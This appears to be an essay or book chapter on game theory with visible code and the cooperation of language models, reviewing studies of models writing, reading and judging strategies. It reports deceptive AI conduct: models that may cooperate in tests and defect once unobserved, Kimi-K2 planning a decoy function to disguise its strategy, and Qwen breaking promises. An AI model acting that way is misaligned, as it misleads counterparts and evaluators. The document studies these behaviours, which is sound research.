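Without the host, each company runs its own software and sends the other only a copy of the text. A company can send the text of the copy-checker but run a program that always defects. If the other company is running the copy-checker, its program reads the text, finds a match and cooperates, and the company that cheated gets 3.

The other company can do the same. Whatever the two publish, each does better by running a program that defects, so both defect and get 1. Exchanging code has left them in the base game. The published code is no more binding than a promise, because each company can make the undetectable deviations discussed earlier, changing its action without changing anything the other sees.

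Reconsidering isn't always a problem, however. Lin and colleagues have a language model read an opponent's current program, write a reply to it, and keep revising the reply based on its payoffs and software test results. They tried this on coordination games and a foraging task, not on the prisoner's dilemma. A designer who used this method against FairBot, the program that cooperates if it can prove that the other will, could revise her program as often as she liked. But as long as FairBot reads the final version, she can't do better than submit a program that FairBot can prove will cooperate. She can get 3 only if she can revise her program again after FairBot has read it.

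The companies could also check each other's software. Suppose that a company that swaps its program has a probability *v* of being caught before either program acts, and that the other side then defects. The swap has an expected payoff of

*v* + 3(1 − *v*) = 3 − 2*v*,

which is less than 2 if *v* is above one half. So with these payoffs, even a check that misses four swaps in ten is good enough, provided both companies face it. A contract that fined a company more than 1 for swapping would also work, but in a different way. The check lets the other side respond to the swap, whereas the fine changes the payoffs, like the court's fine on defectors.

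### Visible instructions and hidden weights

A language model's behaviour depends on its instructions, which its owner writes in ordinary language, and on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Suppose each company now uses a language model and publishes these instructions, but not the model's weights: "Cooperate if the other side's instructions tell it to cooperate with you on the same terms. Otherwise defect."

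The model is a program, just as the copy-checker is. Someone who knew the weights and the input could in principle work out how likely it was to cooperate. The other side can't do this because the companies have published only part of the program, and it would have trouble even if it had the weights. Lin and colleagues describe neural networks as opaque lists of numbers that other agents cannot understand, which is why they use source code instead.

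The hidden part can matter a great deal, because two models with the same visible text can play very differently. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports an experiment in which 25 models played the same games from the same written rules. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated until the ninth round and defected in the tenth. Knowing which company made a model helps predict its play in some cases but not in others. Anthropic's models all cooperated between 69 and 72 per cent of the time, while Google's ranged from 8 to 57 per cent. The rules didn't tell the models to cooperate, and explicit instructions would probably make them behave more alike.

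Suppose that the first company's model follows an instruction to cooperate with probability *r*, and otherwise defects. The second company's model does the same with probability *s*. If the models act independently, the first company expects

2*rs* + 3(1 − *r*)*s* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*) = 1 + 2*s* − *r*.

Each company therefore benefits if the other's model is reliable but loses if its own model is reliable. If both models are 90 per cent reliable, each company gets 1.9, but either could get 2.8 by secretly switching to a model that always defects.

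So if the companies can choose their weights in secret, publishing the instructions leaves them in the base game, and both should defect. Publishing them does make a difference if each company is stuck with a model it can't alter or replace, even if the weights are hidden. With models that are 90 per cent reliable, a company that publishes the conditional instructions gets 1.9, while one that publishes instructions to defect gets only 1 if the other side's model responds by defecting.

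A host could also run the same known model on both sets of instructions. The companies would then choose only the text, which the model would interpret much as a computer interprets a program. This would again be a program game, though with a less predictable interpreter.

Outsiders could also test a model without seeing its weights. But Duclaux and colleagues note that if the other player sees only how a program behaves on certain test inputs, its owner can still deviate on every other input without being detected. Testing can deter this only if the program can't distinguish a test from the real encounter. They connect this with the worry that AI systems may notice when someone is evaluating them. A model could then cooperate in tests and defect afterwards, even if nobody changed it in between.

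A model's announcements about its own plans are useful but imperfect evidence of what it will do, because they don't bind it. In one of the games in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), language models could contribute up to 20 tokens each. One model, Qwen, made 143 explicit promises, such as to contribute 15 tokens. It kept most of them but broke 13.3 per cent, a rate roughly ten times higher than any other model's.

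### Programs by people and by language models

Reading a program is useful only if the reader can understand it. In 2013 the online forum LessWrong held a one-round tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, offered a sample entry that ran the opponent's code to see whether it would cooperate with a program that always cooperates, then chose its own move accordingly. According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the three highest scorers among the 21 entries ignored their opponents' code and chose at random, with the winner biased towards defecting.

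The tournament doesn't show that reading code is unhelpful. So many programs were random that three entries that behaved identically got noticeably different scores. When a forum reader reran the tournament a hundred times, the original winner came third on average, and the other two random programs dropped to sixth and seventh. The new leader cooperated with a simple unconditional cooperator and otherwise waited nine seconds before defecting. Its author hoped that programs trying to simulate it would run out of time and score nothing. The tournament is better evidence that analysing other people's code was difficult, and that a program can be written to make this harder even when its code is visible.

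Language models have made it much easier to predict a program's behaviour from its code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could do this for 239 programs written by people for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A model read each program's code and had to say whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The researchers also repeated the test with the comments removed and revealing names replaced by meaningless ones.

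The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6 per cent of the time on the original programs. Its accuracy fell to 84.2 per cent when the researchers replaced every name with a meaningless string, so it wasn't just recognizing famous strategies by their labels. Weaker models needed to reason step by step. Mistral Small was right 40.2 per cent of the time when it answered immediately, but 79.7 per cent when it worked through the code first. All the models were less accurate on programs that make random choices. These models are from 2025 or earlier, so current ones can probably do better.

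This might be accurate enough to support cooperation. By the earlier calculation about people, constrained maximizers who judged both types correctly 88 per cent of the time would do better than straightforward maximizers once constrained maximizers made up about 16 per cent of the population. But the test was easier than the task in a program game. It only required predicting what a program would do against an unconditional cooperator, whereas a player in a program game has to predict how the other program will respond to the player's own code, which may in turn depend on how the player responds to that program.

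### What the models wrote

In their main experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had two copies of the language model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. Each copy described a strategy in words and then turned it into a Python program. The programs played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each received the other's current code. Each copy could then inspect the other's last program and the results so far before writing a new one. Each run repeated this cycle ten times, and each pairing had ten runs. They repeated the experiment with a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour.

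The researchers gave the model one of three objectives. Some copies only had to maximize their score. Others had to maximize it as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent, though they could defend themselves. The third kind could mislead the opponent whenever this benefited them. All three generally did best against the cooperative kind, which suggests that they exploited it, but the exploitation was moderate. The deceptive kind didn't do much better than its opponents.

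The researchers also measured how much each program used the code it received. This was highest in the first set of ten rounds and then fell sharply, even though Kimi-K2 kept adapting its programs to the opponent. Another model judged that only 9.9 per cent of the strategies in later sets had been developed without reference to the opponent's previous one. Kimi-K2 still read the opponent's code between matches, but its programs relied increasingly on past moves. In the prisoner's dilemma they also became simpler, and many resembled tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

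It is hard to attribute any cooperation to transparency because the players met for ten rounds at a time and then met again, so they could reward and punish each other as in any repeated game. Binmore would expect programs like tit-for-tat in these conditions. To isolate the effect of visible code, the experiment would need a version in which the same models wrote programs for the same number of rounds but couldn't see each other's code.

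Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which more successful objectives spread. In the coin game, the plain score-maximizers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. The researchers call the results approximate program equilibria, but they compared only three objectives, and a real program equilibrium requires that no other available program would do better.

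In one run of the coin game, Kimi-K2 planned to disguise its strategy even though its code was visible. It had noticed that its opponent always followed a simple greedy rule, so it designed a program that would predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply. Its written plan was to hide this behind a decoy function whose code and comments looked like another greedy rule. The program it produced left out the decoy and predicted the opponent's move openly.

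Kimi-K2's decoy would have worked only if the opponent misunderstood the code, because the opponent would have received the same code that the host ran. This matters for the theorem about undetectable deviations. If a reader can't tell a program that cooperates from a complicated one that defects, the programmer can deviate undetectably even though the reader has the full text. Such deviations become harder to achieve as agents get better at reading code, but may become easier as they get better at writing it.

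In a smaller experiment, the researchers tried to make the copy-checker less fragile. They asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate if the opponent's code is similar enough to their own. The two programs in each match came from separate requests. Over ten matches of twenty rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves, and after a round of mutual cooperation they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. This is encouraging, because two separately written copy-checkers would almost certainly have defected against each other. But the researchers also suggested in their instructions that the programs start by cooperating and fall back on a strategy such as tit-for-tat, which could have produced much the same result without comparing code.

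Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that they studied only two players and two games, that their agents had perfect access to each other's code, and that the models had probably been trained on text about these strategies. Their results show what language models design when they have to write programs for a repeated game with visible code. They don't establish whether it is rational to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

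### Strategies in ordinary language

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) replaces programs with short English documents that everyone can read, one for each player's strategy. In a dictator game, one player decides how to divide an endowment and the other has no say. Here the dictator can either share the endowment equally or take all of it, and the decision can depend on the other player's document. Each pair of strategies meets twice, so each gets a turn as dictator.

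The endowment is 60, and a player who receives *v* gets a payoff of ln(1 + *v*), which means that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. A dictator who shares therefore gets ln 31, or about 3.434, and so does the recipient. A dictator who takes everything gets ln 61, or about 4.111, and the recipient gets 0. Adding up the two turns gives this table:

| | Second player shares | Second player takes |
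|---|---|---|
| First player shares | 6.868, 6.868 | 3.434, 7.545 |
| First player takes | 7.545, 3.434 | 4.111, 4.111 |

These payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other player does, taking yields 0.677 more than sharing, but both players prefer mutual sharing to mutual taking. This ordering depends on each extra unit of the endowment being worth less than the one before. If each unit were worth the same, both players would end up with 60 whether they both shared or both took, and there would be no dilemma.

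Nine strategies took part, and each played every strategy, including a copy of itself.

| Strategy | When it shares | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | The other player would share with it | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | The other player is cooperative but not overly generous | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | The other player would share with an unconditional sharer | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | The other player reciprocates cooperation | 56.3 |
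| Anti-exploiter | The other player seems cooperative or kind | 55.6 |
| Universalizability | Copies of the other player would share with each other | 55.6 |
| Intelligence | The other player's decisions depend on whom it meets | 52.9 |
| Generous | Always | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Never | 40.4 |

All seven conditional strategies beat both unconditional ones. Selfish does badly because only Generous shares with it. Cooperation coalition also takes from Generous, but several other strategies share with it, so it weakly dominates Selfish. Mirror doesn't weakly dominate Selfish, because Mirror shares with Generous. With 28 more copies of Generous in the tournament, Selfish would overtake Mirror, but it could never overtake Cooperation coalition.

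As in the program game, a population of only Selfish players would still be in equilibrium, and no strategy could be best against every document someone might write.

Claude Opus 4.6 judges this tournament rather than playing in it. It reads the two documents and decides what the dictator's document implies in each case. It has nothing to gain or lose, and its instructions are to follow only the dictator's strategy. The results therefore measure how well nine texts do when a fairly consistent reader applies them, not whether Claude would share if it were in a prisoner's dilemma itself. Glass checked this consistency by having two other models judge the same 81 cases. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 in 79 cases, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with it in 78.

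The adjudicating model does determine the outcome when two Mirrors meet. Each shares if the other would, so the rule is consistent with both sharing or both taking. Mintoff found the same gap in Gauthier's definition. FairBot closes it with a theorem in logic, but here the model picks the cooperative answer. In an example that Glass reproduces, the model's output describes reciprocal strategies as cooperative in spirit and compares them to tit-for-tat. Glass accepts that logic doesn't require this and calls it "a disposition of the arena, not a property of any strategy". If the model picked taking instead, two Mirrors would get 4.111 each instead of 6.868.

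Players who all want to cooperate conditionally may also fail to cooperate with each other. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous because Generous subsidizes selfish players by sharing with everyone. Chivalry takes from any player that would take from an unconditional sharer such as Generous. Cooperation coalition and Chivalry therefore take from each other, although both would share with a Mirror. When Glass simulated 2,000 populations under strong selection, about 80 per cent of them settled into a mixture of Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator, in which Generous had almost disappeared. In the other 20 per cent, both Chivalry and Generous survived.

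### Does the written game need a new theory of rationality?

Glass thinks the tournament rewards functional decision theory, on which an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure occurs. In any single encounter, with all other decisions held fixed, a dictator gets 0.677 more by taking. Glass says a causal decision theorist would therefore always take, and Selfish came last. Mirror does better because the game offers "no decision node at which to deviate unobserved". A document that took where Mirror shares would be a different document, and other strategies would treat it differently.

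This is a good description of the game, but it doesn't count against causal decision theory. The causal argument for taking applies to someone who decides whether to share after the other player has finished reading, and nobody in this tournament does that. The author decides what to write, and the adjudicating model then applies the text. What she writes causes the model to treat her differently when she is the recipient. So if she expects to meet these nine strategies equally often, a causal decision theorist would tell her to submit Mirror, which has the highest total. She would choose Selfish only if she mistook the document game for the base game, which is the mistake Binmore warns against.

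Glass also considers what happens outside the tournament, where nobody can guarantee that a player's conduct matches its document. We would then have to investigate the player, which might be trying to look good. The companies that publish their instructions but hide their weights are in this position. A good result in the tournament gives them a reason to publish a document like Mirror's, but a reason to follow it only if the other side could detect a violation.

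### When the running model makes the choice

An experiment bears more directly on rational choice if a language model has to choose an action itself and cannot affect what the other player does. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, put nine models in such a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Without further information, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. The researchers then told each model how similar it was to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, and sampled its decision ten times at each level.

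The score adds to what the players know, but it stays the same whatever the model decides, so the model can defect without the other player noticing. The dominance argument still applies, and Binmore couldn't object that a cooperating model has been given a more convenient game.

Six of the nine models always defected at 0 per cent similarity, became fully cooperative somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent, and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80 per cent similarity, its highest rate, but went back to defecting at higher levels. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

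Most of the models that cooperated seem to have done so out of self-interest. The researchers used another model to look for 17 kinds of justification in the models' written reasoning. Maximizing one's own payoff was important in every condition, while concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. As similarity rose, the models increasingly argued that a similar player would probably make the same choice. This is the reasoning of evidential decision theory, as in the earlier example of the replica in the next cell. GPT-5.4 mini tended to reason causally instead, treating the other player's decision as something it couldn't affect.

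In the replica example, cooperation had the higher expected payoff if the probability *q* of a matching choice was above three quarters. That calculation assumed that a player who didn't match would do the opposite, whereas most of the models assumed that such a player would defect. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2*q*, and defecting always yields 1, so cooperation is better when *q* is above one half.

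Kundu and colleagues build a similar idea into a new kind of equilibrium. A player who considers switching assumes that the other will make the same switch with probability *b* and otherwise stay put. The expected payoff from abandoning mutual cooperation is then *b* + 3(1 − *b*) = 3 − 2*b*, compared with 2 for staying. The expected payoff from abandoning mutual defection is 2*b*, compared with 1 for staying. If *b* is above one half, mutual cooperation is stable and mutual defection isn't. If *b* is 0, the new equilibrium reduces to the Nash equilibrium.

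The formula 3 − 2*b* also gave the payoff from swapping a program when there was a chance of being caught. In that case, a check that catches the swap causes the other side to defect, so a causal decision theorist must consider it. In the similarity experiment, however, a model's defection is only evidence that the other will defect too, and a causal decision theorist would ignore it. Kundu and colleagues recognize this and offer their equilibrium mainly as a description of how language models behave. They doubt they can settle whether an ideally rational agent would behave the same way.

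The models weren't very good at judging the evidence either. It made little difference whether the researchers said the similarity score came from a test about decision theory, moral dilemmas or everyday interests. Some models even cooperated because of scores that supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 treated such scores as meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent. An evidential decision theorist has no reason to cooperate because of matching coin tosses, so probably not all of these models were following that theory.

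Real similarity scores produced mixed results. On a scale from 1 (constant mutual defection) to 2 (constant mutual cooperation), the models averaged 1.73 when the score came from how often they agreed about moral questions. They averaged only 1.02 when it came from a very difficult academic exam, on which their answers differed a lot. When the models instead read each other's exam answers and explanations and judged the similarity themselves, the average rose to 1.62. They tended to think they were more alike than their answers indicated.

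If two agents are the same model with the same instructions, each agent's choice is much stronger evidence of what the other will choose. People are never in this situation, but Kundu and colleagues point out that software agents may use the same module to make their decisions. This makes the disagreement between causal and evidential decision theory more practical than it used to be, but doesn't resolve it. It also doesn't help Gauthier much, since his constrained maximizer cooperates because of a disposition that others can see and respond to, whereas these models cooperate because of what their own choice suggests about the other's.

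A company choosing which model to use is in a different position from the model, because its choice affects what other companies' models do. If it knows that those models will cooperate with similar ones, it can choose a model that gets a high similarity score. Oesterheld and others have studied a game of this kind, in which players submit policies that respond to a measure of how different the two policies are. The company is then designing an agent for a game in which similarity is visible, and orthodox theory can handle that problem. But if the score comes from questions about morality or personality, the company might find a model that gives all the expected answers and still defects in the prisoner's dilemma. The others would see a high score and cooperate, and the company would get a payoff of 3.
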